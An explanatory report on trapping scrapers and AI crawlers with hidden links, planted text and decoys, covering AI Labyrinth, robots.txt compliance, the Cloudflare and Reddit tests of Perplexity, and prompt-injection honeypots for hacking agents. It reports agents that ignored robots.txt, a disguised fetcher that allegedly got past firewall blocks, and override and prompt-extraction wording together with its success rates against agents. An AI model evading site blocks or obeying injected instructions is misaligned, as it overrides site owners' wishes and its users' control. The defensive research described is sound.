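The researchers reasoned in the same way, and the median delays ranged from 5 to 548 days across harvesters. But D, their clearest example of a professional seller, had a median of 5 days, which they attributed to efficient selling. A short delay is therefore compatible with either explanation. Stringhini and colleagues describe their method as giving "indications rather than strict evidence".

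### Two machines, but no names

A message to one of these traps shows that an address given to one machine later reached whoever controlled the machine that sent the message. It doesn't show how many people handled the address in between. Xu and colleagues point out that one harvester may supply several spammers and one spammer may use several harvesters. They found ten very active harvesters with neighbouring network addresses, all belonging to a rogue internet provider, but couldn't tell whether one spammer or a group ran them.

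The owner of a listed machine may also be innocent. Project Honey Pot warns that criminals hijack network addresses, deceive hosting companies and infect other people's computers. To identify a person, an investigator needs evidence from outside the trap, such as an internet provider's customer records.

Sometimes the harvester never visits the page. In the experiment by Stringhini and colleagues, two of the trap addresses that received spam had been given only to a visitor that called itself Googlebot and came from Google's network. Google was presumably indexing the page. The researchers suspect that a harvester then took the addresses from the search engine, and they found harvesting software advertised as offering "Access to the Google cache". The unique address correctly identified the request, but blocking that visitor would have blocked Google without stopping the harvester.

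### Four properties of the method

Project Honey Pot's traps can link a harvest to a later message because they combine four properties:

1. Uniqueness. The project gives each address to one visitor only, so a message points back to a single request. The address must also be hard to guess, or the spammer might never have needed the page.
2. Invisibility to people. Ordinary readers don't see the link or the address, so a visitor who collects it is probably a program. The price is that the trap misses anyone who copies addresses by hand.
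3. A recorded time. The project can measure the delay, and an investigator can ask who was using a network address at that moment. On the German home connections in the 2014 study, customers received a new network address every 24 hours, so the address without the time would have identified nobody.
4. A later act that reveals use. Somebody sends mail to the address, which shows that the visitor did more than fetch the page.

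Waiting for spam to reach the address given to a visitor matters most for avoiding false accusations. Project Honey Pot classes only 2.70% of the visitors to its decoy pages as harvesters. The rest include search engines, and no doubt some harvesters who collected addresses that have not yet received spam. If the project had treated every visit to a hidden page as proof of harvesting, most of its accusations would have lacked any evidence of misuse.

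## Hidden links and decoy pages for AI crawlers

Spam exposes an email harvester, but website owners rarely get a similar second signal from an AI crawler, because a company that trains a model on a page has no reason to write to the page's owner. In March 2025 Cloudflare, whose founders had created Project Honey Pot, released a decoy called AI Labyrinth. Cloudflare counts a visit to the decoy as evidence, without waiting for a second signal.

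### How AI Labyrinth works

AI Labyrinth is optional and available even on Cloudflare's free plan. According to *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), Cloudflare generates the decoy pages in advance because generating them during a visit could slow a website down. A language model produces a varied list of topics, then writes a page about each one. Cloudflare removes anything that could run as malicious code in a browser and stores the finished pages. The pages contain real scientific facts, to avoid spreading misinformation, but their content is unrelated to the website that uses them.

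Suppose the owner of the recipe site turns the feature on. When Cloudflare suspects that a visitor requesting her pancake recipe is scraping for AI, it inserts links to the decoy pages into the recipe's source code, where human readers won't see them. The decoy pages carry tags that tell search engines not to index them, which protects her site's standing in search results. If the visitor follows the links, it wastes time on irrelevant pages, and Cloudflare uses the record of its visit to improve its software for recognising automated visitors. Cloudflare uses decoys instead of blocking the visitor because it has found that blocking alerts operators, who then change their methods.

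Cloudflare's documentation page *AI Labyrinth* described much the same system in August 2026. The hidden links carry a "nofollow" tag, which marks them as links crawlers should not follow, so a crawler that respects the tag never reaches the decoy pages. Cloudflare records details of the crawlers that do reach them and uses those details for every customer who has chosen to block AI crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a million customers had made that choice by July 2025. One mistaken identification could therefore block a visitor from many websites.

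### Who goes four links deep

Cloudflare argues that these hits can be trusted because "no real human would go four links deep" into a maze of generated nonsense. This is plausible, since a person would have to come across an invisible link and then choose three more on pages about a subject she hadn't asked about. But Cloudflare gives no measurements to support the claim, and in the same announcement it expresses "high confidence" that anyone who follows the links at all is automated. A single visit is much weaker evidence because it can have an innocent cause, such as a screen reader that reads out hidden links or a security program that checks every link on a page.

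Going deep into a maze is a sign of automation but not of bad intent. Zhang and colleagues ran the same crawl on an ordinary website and on a copy of Iocaine, a program that serves an endless maze of generated pages. The crawl of the ordinary site ended after 395 requests because there was nothing left to fetch. In the maze, each request revealed more than four new addresses on average, and 5,053 had not been fetched when the researchers stopped the crawl at 1,500 requests. Any crawler that follows every link it finds will go past the fourth page unless its operator has set a limit.

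A larger problem is that Cloudflare shows the links only to visitors it already suspects. Suppose the recipe site has 10,000 visitors in a month and Cloudflare suspects 200 of them. If 120 of the suspects follow the links, and all 120 are scrapers, there are no false positives. But the other 9,800 visitors never received the links, so we don't know how many of them would have followed them. At launch, Cloudflare estimated that AI crawlers made just under 1% of all requests to its network. Scrapers are far more common among suspects than among visitors in general, which makes almost any test given to suspects look accurate.

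Neither Cloudflare's 2025 announcement nor its 2026 documentation gives any error rate. To measure one for all visitors, Cloudflare would have to show the links to a random sample of them and find out by some other means which ones were scrapers. The decoy also can't detect a scraper that passes for an ordinary reader, because that scraper never sees the links. Fayolle and colleagues left AI Labyrinth out of their comparison of defences because it only redirects visitors that Cloudflare's other tools have already identified.

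Cloudflare acknowledged at launch that automated visitors had learned to look for hidden links, and said it would build networks of decoy pages that were harder to spot. Zeng, Luo and Li (2026), in *WebMaze*, tested a system of this kind in the laboratory. WebMaze copies the design of a website's own pages and puts its links where the site already has similar ones, so a program that skipped every link of that type would miss real pages too. The researchers ran three scanners, which use a language model to look for security holes, on 12 web applications. On average, 93.0% of the different pages a scanner requested were decoys. Warning the scanners about the decoys and telling them to avoid them made little difference, as each scanner's average remained at least 85.6%.

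The experiment shows that decoys can occupy a program driven by a language model, but it does not show that a visitor who enters them is such a program. Two of the three scanners can also reach decoys without following a link, by trying common addresses from a list, as much simpler programs do. More convincing decoys might also catch more people. Zeng and colleagues checked for this only by having one author browse the sites, and that author noticed nothing unusual.

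### Turning a rule into a test

A hit on a hidden page suggests that the visitor was automated, but many automated visitors are welcome. The recipe site's owner can tell whether a visitor ignored her wishes only if she has stated them. Her robots.txt file already forbids crawlers to fetch /pantry/. If she adds a hidden link to /pantry/ on her home page, a crawler that obeys the file will not follow it. A crawler that fetches the page has either not read the file or disregarded it.

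A hit on /pantry/ is good evidence of automation because people can't see the link, and the ban makes it evidence that the visitor lacked permission, as far as robots.txt can withhold it. The hit doesn't show that a language model was involved, and it identifies the operator only if the visitor's network address is on a list that the operator publishes. Without the hidden link, the only public mention of /pantry/ would be in robots.txt. A visitor who requested the page would then probably have read the file and gone looking for what the owner wanted to keep private, which a curious person could do as easily as a program.

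The ban must also apply to the crawler in question. Suppose the owner forbids /pantry/ in the part of robots.txt addressed to all robots, and has a separate part for GPTBot that forbids only /photos/. Under the standard, a crawler follows the part that names it and ignores the general part, so GPTBot may fetch /pantry/ without breaching the rules. To prevent this, she needs to repeat the ban under every name in the file.

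Many website owners have never stated a rule for AI crawlers. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt rules of 569 startup websites on 7 October 2026. They found that 82.1% named no AI crawler, and that only 18 sites barred any training-data crawler from the common pages they checked, such as the home page and the price list. News publishers restrict AI crawlers much more often, so these figures don't describe the web as a whole.

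Some decoys have no rule against crawling them. Nepenthes, a program that serves crawlers an endless maze of pages, allows them in by default in robots.txt. Common Crawl, a public web archive that AI developers use for training data, captured pages from the Nepenthes developer's own maze 511 times between January and June 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. Although each capture was a hit on a decoy, none broke a rule. A similar service called Poison Fountain returns generated text for every address, including robots.txt, where a crawler would look for the rules.

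Zhang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl's archive, and found one page of the Nepenthes maze in it. The time recorded in the dataset matched, to the second, the time of Common Crawl's visit. Common Crawl had therefore fetched and archived the page, and FineWeb's creators had released it as training data, all without violating the site's robots.txt.

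### How well crawlers obey robots.txt

A forbidden page is a useful test only if some crawlers obey the ban. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied 3.9 million requests to 36 websites run by their university, which they observed for 40 days. They also carried out an experiment on one busy site, using four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each:

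- The site's usual file closed only a few minor addresses.
- The second version asked automated visitors to wait 30 seconds between pages.
- The third allowed most of them to fetch only pages under /page-data/.
- The fourth closed the whole site to most of them.

At the university's request, eight crawlers, including Google's and Bing's, were exempt from the two strictest versions.

The pages were real and people also visited them, so the researchers identified automated visitors by the names they gave. For the second version, they calculated the share of a program's pauses that lasted at least 30 seconds, and for the other two, the share of its requests that were for permitted pages. When the whole site was closed, the only permitted request was for robots.txt, so a program scored 100% if it read that file and requested nothing else.

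| Type of visitor | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to /page-data/ | Stayed off the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEO crawlers, which collect data on search rankings | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers, which collect training data | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Headless browsers, which run without a visible window | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Across all nine types in the study, average compliance was 62% for the waiting rule, 31% for the partial ban and 26% for the full ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that automated visitors are less likely to obey stricter rules. However, the 62% figure overstates obedience to the waiting rule, because a visitor that made only one request counted as having waited, and many programs already kept to that pace before the rule was introduced.

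The differences between individual crawlers are more informative. GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot both scored 100% under the full ban, a statistically significant change from their usual behaviour. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, scored 3%, and PerplexityBot scored 20%. The row for AI assistants seems to reflect only ChatGPT-User, since the figures are identical. Kim and colleagues listed OpenAI as promising that ChatGPT-User would respect robots.txt. OpenAI now says the file may not apply to ChatGPT-User, so that program's perfect score may no longer hold.

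Some programs broke the rules because they hadn't read them. Of the 47 programs that the researchers examined under each of the two bans, 15 never fetched robots.txt while the ban was in force. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week. Each version was in place for only two weeks, so some programs that seemed to break the rules may have been following the previous version. The recipe site's owner should therefore forbid /pantry/ in robots.txt well before she adds a link to it.

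### False names

Kim and colleagues also looked for visitors that used another program's name. They checked which company's network each visit came from, because they had scrambled the network addresses in their logs to protect privacy and couldn't compare them with operators' published lists. If more than 90% of the visits under one name came from a single network, they treated the rest as possible fakes.

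They found suspicious visits using 18 crawler names. Of 9,103 visits under the name Googlebot, 33 came from unexpected networks, including a Spanish telephone company's. The same was true of 381 of the 15,132 visits under the name Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu. This many impostors could explain only a small part of the disobedience, although the university's own filters had probably blocked others.

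The method can also wrongly flag genuine crawlers. The suspicious visits included some by AhrefsBot from a network that, judging by its name, belongs to Ahrefs, and some by Bing's crawler from a second Microsoft network. A site owner who still has the full addresses can avoid such errors by checking them against the operator's list, if there is one.

### Visits that a ban doesn't explain

AI agents that browse for a user may ignore robots.txt. Fayolle and colleagues sent 12 tools to a test site whose only defence was that file, and only Scrapy, a conventional scraping program that obeys robots.txt by default, stayed away. All six language-model agents entered the site. This shows that robots.txt doesn't stop such agents, but they may not have knowingly broken a rule, because the researchers had told them to visit and had based the file on a recommended list of crawler names.

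Chatbots can also repeat a site's text after a ban on robots even if no crawler has broken the ban. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), Seiden, Kim and colleagues built 20 websites about invented people and companies. They gave each distinct visitor different details, such as a different home town, so that a chatbot's answer would show which visitor's copy it came from. After two months they banned all robots from ten of the sites and took the other ten offline. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots that had repeated the details continued to do so for both groups of sites. Most likely, the chatbots or the search engines they relied on had stored the pages earlier. To test whether crawlers obey a ban, the researchers would have needed to ban robots from the day the sites opened.

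The experiment also shows that a visitor's name in a log may be a poor guide to who ends up with the text. Six of the 18 chatbots repeated details that Seiden and colleagues had served to visitors identifying themselves as ordinary browsers. Ten repeated details served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, often though the chatbot's developer had no connection to the search engine. For example, Alibaba's chatbot Qwen repeated details served to Googlebot, on visits that came from Google's network. Blocking Googlebot would have removed the site from Google's search results.

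## Planted text that reappeared in Perplexity's answers

Seiden and colleagues looked for planted details in the answers of many chatbots. Cloudflare and the discussion site Reddit have each used planted text to accuse one company, Perplexity, whose "answer engine" searches the web and has a language model write a reply with links to its sources. Cloudflare published its test in August 2025, and Reddit described its own in a lawsuit that October. Each company put text where it thought Perplexity had no permitted way to get it, then asked Perplexity about it.

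### Cloudflare's unlisted websites

Some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still access their pages after they had disallowed it in robots.txt and used a firewall to block its two declared programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. To investigate, Cloudflare set up websites on several newly bought domains. No search engine had indexed the sites, and Cloudflare had not made them publicly discoverable. Their robots.txt files disallowed all automated visitors from every page, and the firewall blocked both of Perplexity's declared programs.

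Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the domains, and it gave detailed information about their content. Unlike the chatbots that Seiden and colleagues tested, Perplexity can't have relied on copies made before the ban, because Cloudflare had closed the sites to robots from the start. The sites were also too new to be in a model's training data.

Cloudflare attributes this to the disguised visitor described earlier, which presented itself as Chrome on a Mac and used network addresses missing from Perplexity's published list. When that visitor was blocked too, Perplexity still tried to answer using other websites, but its answers were less specific and lacked details from the original pages. This is the best evidence for Cloudflare's explanation, because the block should have made no difference if the text had been reaching Perplexity some other way. Cloudflare doesn't state how many sites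 or questions it tested to get this result.

Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. Its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, fetched robots.txt, found the ban and stopped. Cloudflare then lifted the ban and served a block page instead. ChatGPT-User stopped again, and no other visitor came in its place. So a chatbot's fetcher could read and follow such instructions, at least under OpenAI's policy at the time.

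Cloudflare also estimated Perplexity's traffic to websites in general, putting the declared programs at 20 to 25 million requests a day and the disguised browser at 3 to 6 million, spread over tens of thousands of domains. On those figures, the disguised browser made between a tenth and a quarter of Perplexity's requests. Cloudflare identified the disguised requests with machine learning and network signals, not planted text, and has not published those methods in detail. The estimate could therefore be wrong even if the planted-text test was sound.

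### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity answered in a blog post, *Agents or Bots? Making Sense of AI on the Open Web* (2025). It argued that Cloudflare had confused crawling with fetching a page for a user. A crawler systematically visits millions of pages to build a database, whether or not anybody has asked for them. Perplexity's assistant opens a page because a person has just asked a question, such as what reviewers think of a new restaurant. Perplexity said that it uses the page to answer that question and doesn't store it or train models on it. The person could have opened the same page herself, or sent a human assistant to read it. On this view, a company that blocks the request is deciding which tools people may use to read the public web, and Cloudflare can decide this for a large part of it.

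The argument fits the test better than Cloudflare's term "stealth crawling" does. Cloudflare reports that Perplexity could describe the sites when somebody asked about them, but not that Perplexity had discovered them on its own. The test is therefore evidence about fetching pages for a user, and people disagree about whether robots.txt applies to that. It shows little about bulk collection.

But the distinction doesn't explain the disguise. The firewall had refused Perplexity-User, the name Perplexity uses when it fetches pages for people. Perplexity can argue that robots.txt was never meant for a user's assistant, but a refused connection is much harder to misread.

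Perplexity also said that the 3 to 6 million daily requests Cloudflare attributed to it came from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for AI developers, and that Perplexity itself made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. If so, Cloudflare overstated the disguised traffic by a factor of at least 66. Outsiders can't rule this out, because real Chrome browsers also send the user-agent header that Cloudflare published.

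Even so, the 45,000 requests in Perplexity's figure could easily have included a handful to Cloudflare's few new test domains. Cloudflare may have been right about what happened on those sites even if it was badly wrong about the volume of requests.

A Perplexity spokesman told the news site TechCrunch that Cloudflare's post was a sales pitch and that its screenshots did not show Perplexity accessing any content. Cloudflare does have a commercial interest, and in the post it recommends its own blocking tools, which by its count more than two and a half million websites were using to refuse AI training. That interest is a reason to want the full questions, answers and server logs, which the post doesn't include. Repeating the test now would not replace them, because Cloudflare predicted that Perplexity's behaviour would "almost certainly change" once the post was public.

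### Reddit's marked post

Reddit charges AI companies for access to its users' posts and has agreements with Google and OpenAI. According to its *Complaint* (2025), Reddit told Perplexity in May 2024 to stop scraping the site or buy a licence. Perplexity answered that it did not train models on Reddit's content and would respect Reddit's robots.txt. Reddit alleges that Perplexity's citations of Reddit then increased forty-fold.

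Reddit suspected that the text was coming from Google. When a Reddit post matches a search, Google's results page shows an excerpt of it, so anyone who copies enough results pages can collect Reddit's text without visiting Reddit. Three firms sell services that help customers do this: SerpApi in Texas, Oxylabs in Lithuania, and AWMProxy, whose owners Reddit has not been able to find. Figures that Reddit subpoenaed from Google show that the three firms fetched about 3.1 billion results pages with Reddit content in 13 days of July 2025, and that SerpApi fetched about 1.8 billion of these. SerpApi also listed Perplexity as a customer on its website. Perplexity could therefore have been getting Reddit's posts from SerpApi, but this evidence doesn't show that it was.

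Reddit created a test post that it compares to a marked banknote. In paragraph 71 of its complaint, Reddit states that only Google's search engine could crawl the post and that the text was nowhere else on the internet. Within hours, the text appeared in Perplexity's answers.

If that description is accurate, the test rules out several innocent explanations. The text was too new for a model to have learned it in training. Perplexity couldn't have found it through another search engine, such as Bing, or on a website that had quoted it. Its declared crawler couldn't have collected the text from Reddit either.

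The result doesn't show that Perplexity ignored Reddit's robots.txt, although PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers* treats it as contradicting the company's claim that it respects robots.txt. If the text came from Google's results pages, nobody needed to fetch anything from Reddit. The relevant rules would then be Google's. Its terms of service forbid automated copying of its results in violation of its own robots.txt.

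### Who did the copying

Reddit concludes that Perplexity could have obtained the text only if "it and/or its Co-Defendants" had scraped Google's results. Perplexity might have copied the results pages itself or bought the text from any of the three co-defendants. A fourth firm that Reddit hasn't sued might also have supplied it. The planted post can't be used to tell which of these happened, because Google shows the same excerpt to everyone.

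Dictionary publishers ran into this problem long before answer engines existed. The 2001 *New Oxford American Dictionary* contained "esquivalience", an invented word that its editors included to catch copyists. It supposedly meant the wilful avoidance of one's official duties. The word later appeared on Dictionary.com, which cited a different dictionary, *Webster's New Millennium*, as its source. Somebody had evidently copied from Oxford, but Dictionary.com may have got the word indirectly.

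The complaint doesn't explain how Reddit kept other crawlers away from the post. If Reddit relied on robots.txt or on a crawler identifying itself as Googlebot, and didn't check network addresses, another program could have read the post directly from Reddit.

Even a page that only Google can fetch may be visible to other people through Google's own tools. In July 2024 a director of the consultancy Merj used a Google tool for testing web pages to check whether Reddit was giving Google a different robots.txt from everyone else's (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*). The tool fetched Reddit's response as Googlebot receives it, and he found that Google was getting a separate file. Someone might have been able to read the test post in the same way. Nothing suggests that Perplexity did, but a post that only Google could crawl was not necessarily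 visible only in Google's search results.

Testers can leak planted material themselves. In 2011 Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results for Bing. Google had invented about a hundred nonsense searches, attached an irrelevant page to each, and had its engineers run them at home. Within weeks Bing was returning the planted pages for a few of the searches. The engineers had used Microsoft's browser with the Bing toolbar, and Microsoft said it learned from the clicks of customers who agreed to share them. Bing had probably picked up the planted results from the engineers' own browsers. An employee who opened Reddit's test post in a browser with an AI assistant might have passed on the text in a similar way.

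### Records that would let an outsider check

Paragraph 71 doesn't give the post's wording or date, the questions that Reddit put to Perplexity, or the answers. To check the claim, an outsider would need:

- the post itself, with the time of publication and the rule that kept other crawlers out;
- Reddit's log of every request for the post, including those from its own staff;
- the exact questions and answers, with times and the links that Perplexity cited, including any attempts that failed;
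- the excerpt that Google displayed, and Google's log of the searches that returned it.

The wording of the questions matters because a tester can give the answer away. If Reddit's staff quoted a distinctive sentence from the post and asked Perplexity where it came from, an answer containing that sentence would prove little. Google's excerpt is often shorter than the post, so an answer that stopped where the excerpt stopped would suggest that the text came from the results page, while one that continued further would mean that somebody had fetched the post itself.

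Google's log would be the most valuable record. Ordinary searches return popular posts millions of times, but hardly anyone would search for the subject of an invented post in its first few hours, so Google might be able to list every request that returned it and check whether any came from machines it associates with SerpApi. Google has already given Reddit counts of each firm's requests, so it has some way of telling the firms apart.

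### What the court has decided

Planted text can prove copying without proving that the copying was illegal. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had put false entries in its directory, and four of them appeared in a competitor's. The US Supreme Court accepted that the competitor had copied the entries but ruled in the competitor's favour, because plain names and numbers weren't original enough for copyright.

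Reddit's main claim avoids some of that difficulty. It relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. The measure here is SearchGuard, which Google uses to try to keep automated programs out of its search results while still letting people see them. The law applies to whoever bypasses the measure, not to someone who only uses the text afterwards, so Reddit's "and/or" is a legal weakness as well as a gap in the experiment.

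Perplexity (2026) made this point when it asked the judge to dismiss the case. It called Reddit's conclusion from the test post "speculation in the alternative" and noted that Reddit had described a single instance. It argued that, even on Reddit's account, Perplexity was at the end of a long chain in which users wrote posts, Reddit published them, Google displayed excerpts, other firms collected the results pages, and Perplexity received the text. By then Reddit had amended its complaint to say that the other firms had scraped Google "on Perplexity's behalf". As Perplexity quotes it, the amended paragraph still relies on the same post.

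Reddit's lawyers answered in *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026) that a plaintiff at this stage needs only a plausible claim and doesn't have to set out which searches Perplexity ran, or when. They added that the judge had to draw reasonable inferences in Reddit's favour, including that Perplexity itself had got round SearchGuard to obtain the post. They describe the procedure fairly, but they ask the judge to assume that Perplexity got round SearchGuard, which the test didn't establish.

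On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case proceed. The law firm Loeb & Loeb summarises his reasoning in *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). SerpApi had argued that SearchGuard doesn't control access to anything, since any person can read the same results. The judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents. He found it plausible that Perplexity had circumvented SearchGuard directly, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the searches itself through SerpApi's tool. He dismissed Reddit's claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment, along with one about technology for copying protected works.

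Loeb & Loeb don't mention the test post among the judge's reasons, so it isn't clear whether he gave it any weight. Either way, the ruling doesn't verify the test, because the judge was asking whether Reddit's allegations would support a claim if they were true, and nobody had yet had to produce logs.

### Google's own suit and SerpApi's counterclaims

Google had sued SerpApi in California over the same system, SearchGuard, which Google built. In July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's claims but allowed it to try again. A measure counts under the law only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority. Google doesn't own most of what its results display, and it had not alleged what its licences with the owners provided. Judge Engelmayer, who let Reddit's case proceed, distinguished that decision because Reddit had described specific terms requiring its partners to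 guard against unauthorised access. Google added licence terms to its complaint in August (Southern 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*), and SerpApi asked the court later that month to end the case for good.

On 28 August SerpApi also filed counterclaims against Reddit. Rijo reports that the company accuses Reddit of breaking American antitrust law by giving Google a robots.txt that allows crawling and everybody else one that forbids it. SerpApi says this began on 1 July 2024, six months before Google introduced SearchGuard in January 2025. It argues that Reddit was shutting out Google's rivals during that time with no copyright protection system in place, and that this suggests a commercial motive. Reddit's lawyer had told the court that Reddit was not bringing claims under the copyright act for 2024.

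Judge Engelmayer has since refused to dismiss the main circumvention claim against Oxylabs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits. The site also reports that he paused the exchange of evidence on SerpApi's antitrust counterclaim until he decides whether to dismiss that counterclaim. The pause doesn't cover Reddit's claims, so the search and server logs may still be disclosed.

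### The objection that the suit threatens the open web

Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, has criticised the suit since the week Reddit filed it. The title of Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) states his view. He objects that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts, that SerpApi copied from Google and not from Reddit, and that none of the defendants had signed Reddit's agreement with Google. He also argues that the barriers companies put up to make AI developers pay lock out other people too.

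SerpApi, which has its own business to protect, also makes the point about ownership in *Reddit's Lawsuit Is a Dangerous Attempt to Expand Platform Power*. Reddit's user agreement does leave ownership with its users. But Reddit says it wrote tens of thousands of posts itself, and Judge Engelmayer held that the law lets anyone who suffers the relevant kind of injury sue, whether or not they own the copyright.

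The concern that Reddit's restrictions lock out search engines and archives is harder to dismiss. Rijo reports SerpApi's claim that Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant could no longer index new Reddit discussions after July 2024. Microsoft confirmed that Bing had stopped crawling the site. Reddit had promised that the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, could continue crawling, but SerpApi alleges that Reddit cut it off in August 2025.

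Reddit replies that a page isn't open to every program just because people can read it. Its lawyers compare SearchGuard to airport security, which every passenger must go through, though most do so easily. Reddit also wants posts to disappear when their authors delete them, which it can't ensure once unlicensed firms have copies. The judge took that harm seriously, noting that people discuss subjects such as addiction and trauma on the site. Protecting deletion is a good reason to restrict bulk copying, but a weaker one for letting in one search engine and keeping the others out.

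The test was possible because Reddit limits which search engines can index its site, an arrangement that critics dislike. If every search engine could have indexed the planted text, it might have reached Perplexity through any of them, and Reddit would have learned very little from its reappearance.

### The controls that each test lacked

All of Cloudflare's test sites banned robots, and Cloudflare describes no comparison site that allowed them. Perhaps Perplexity always sends a second, undeclared browser to read a page, even when the first isn't blocked, in which case the undeclared visits weren't a response to the block. Cloudflare could have checked this with three more groups of sites: one with no restrictions, one with only the robots.txt ban, and one with only the firewall. It could also have not asked Perplexity about some of the sites. Visits to those would have suggested that Perplexity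 was crawling after all.

Cloudflare controlled the web server, so it could also have given each visitor a different invented detail, as Seiden and colleagues did. Suppose the disguised browser received a page naming the site's founder as Marta Quill, and each of the other visitors received a different name. If Perplexity then answered "Marta Quill", the text must have come from that request, whether the browser ran on Perplexity's machines or BrowserBase's. This would have resolved much of the dispute about attribution on the test sites, but not the one about total traffic.

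Reddit couldn't do this, because Google stores one copy of a post and shows it to everyone. It could, however, have written several posts and released each by a different route. Google lets a website mark a page "nosnippet", which allows the page to appear in search results without an excerpt of its text. That makes a useful comparison:

| Marked text | How Reddit releases it | What it would mean if Perplexity repeated it |
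|---|---|---|
| A | Google can crawl it and show an excerpt | Somebody copied Google's results or read the post itself |
| B | Google can crawl it but shows no excerpt | Somebody read the post itself, perhaps under Google's name |
| C | Only Reddit's testers can open it | The testers' browsers or accounts leaked it |
| D | Reddit never publishes it | The questions gave it away |

If Perplexity repeated A and none of the others, Google's results pages would be the likely source, but Reddit still wouldn't know which firm had copied them. Google could find out by showing slightly different excerpts to the machines it associates with SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, but only Google could do that.

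More posts would also help. Suppose Reddit wrote 20 posts, let Google display excerpts from ten chosen at random, and kept the excerpts from the other ten hidden. If Perplexity repeated exactly ten posts, and the display had no effect on which ones, the chance that they would be the ten displayed is one in 184,756.

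## Instructions that only a language model should follow

Cloudflare and Reddit planted text and waited for Perplexity to repeat it. A website owner can also plant an instruction and watch whether the visitor follows it. This helps show whether a language model is driving the visitor, which hidden pages can't do. A script and an AI agent that both fetch /pantry/ leave the same entry in the recipe site's log, and more hidden links would only add more identical entries.

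Suppose the site's owner also hides an instruction for automated visitors to state which dish they are looking for. A script that collects links ignores it because it contains no links. An agent's model processes it along with the user's instructions and may follow it. If the server receives the answer "pancakes without eggs", a simple script probably didn't send it. But a person who had opened the source code could have, so the owner needs another test to rule people out.

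### Palisade's server honeypot

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2025) describes an early system that used two such tests. Reworr and Volkov built it at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, to detect hacking agents rather than web crawlers. The honeypot imitated a poorly protected server that accepted typed commands over SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a remote computer. They ran it at ten network addresses for about three months, gave it sensitive-looking domain names, and listed it on search engines that hackers use to find vulnerable machines.

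Attackers who got in found text planted in the welcome message, in the output of common commands and in some files. The text instructed any language model that read it to carry out a new task, a technique known as prompt injection. The first test was whether the attacker carried out the task, which an ordinary script should not be able to do. The second was response time, since a person needs several seconds to read the text and type a reply.

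The researchers chose the wording and the time limit by testing their own hacking agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Telling an agent to ignore its earlier instructions worked 82% of the time on one type and 6% on another. Presenting the new task as an important message worked every time on both. Attempts to make an agent reveal its original instructions succeeded only 40% of the time, so the honeypot tried this after an attacker had responded to the first request. The agents took 1.2 seconds per response on average and typically answered within 1.7 seconds, which became the limit. Ordinary attack scripts responded even faster, in 0.67 seconds, so a fast response could rule out a person but not a script.

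The honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight passed the first test. The researchers call these eight "potential" agents and describe two of them. One responded to the planted text and took a median of 1.72 seconds between commands, so the researchers counted it as passing both tests. The other took 5.9 seconds on average and often more than ten, and they think it was probably a person who happened to do what the text asked.

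The faster attacker barely qualified, with a median slightly over the limit. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* gives a lower figure for most agents, under 1.5 seconds. The limit came from agents running on a single model, and the paper gives no measured times for people, so it is hard to say how often the test would misclassify agents or people. Because so few of the attackers are agents, even a rare error could account for some of the eight.

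There may also have been fewer than eight attackers. In February 2025 Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed six of the eight detections coming from two neighbouring network addresses and listed only one of the eight as having passed both tests. By December 2025 Palisade Research had recorded 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones.

These counts are a poor guide to the number of hacking agents in 2026 because they exclude any agents that ignored the planted text, and models have since become much better at recognising such text.

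### Bait that contains no commands

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) tested decoys with and without prompt-injection wording on hacking tools running on four models. The wording helped in a few cases but generally lowered the decoys' success rate, often because the model or the company serving it recognised the attempted manipulation and refused to continue.

Two of their decoys for detecting agents need no commands. The first is bait so obvious that a skilled human attacker would avoid it, such as a link whose address identifies it as a trap. The models often followed it anyway. The second is a password containing special characters that people and language models read differently. The version an attacker later types shows whether a person or a model copied it. Some characters worked on all four models, but the experiment compared models only with a person. A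 script that copies the raw text might also enter a different version from the person's, so the password is better at ruling out people than ruling out scripts.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculate that an agent running on the most resistant model would fall for at least one of five such decoys more than 90% of the time. This overstates how often a defender would detect the agent, because for bait such as the link, they counted a success when the agent added the false information to its notes. The defender sees nothing until the agent acts on that information.

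### Drosera's signed ticket

Drosera, free software that Rod Trent released in September 2026, applies the idea to websites and replaces the command with a polite request. Each page has a notice asking automated visitors to register by fetching an address on the same site, and to send a header stating in one sentence what they are working on.

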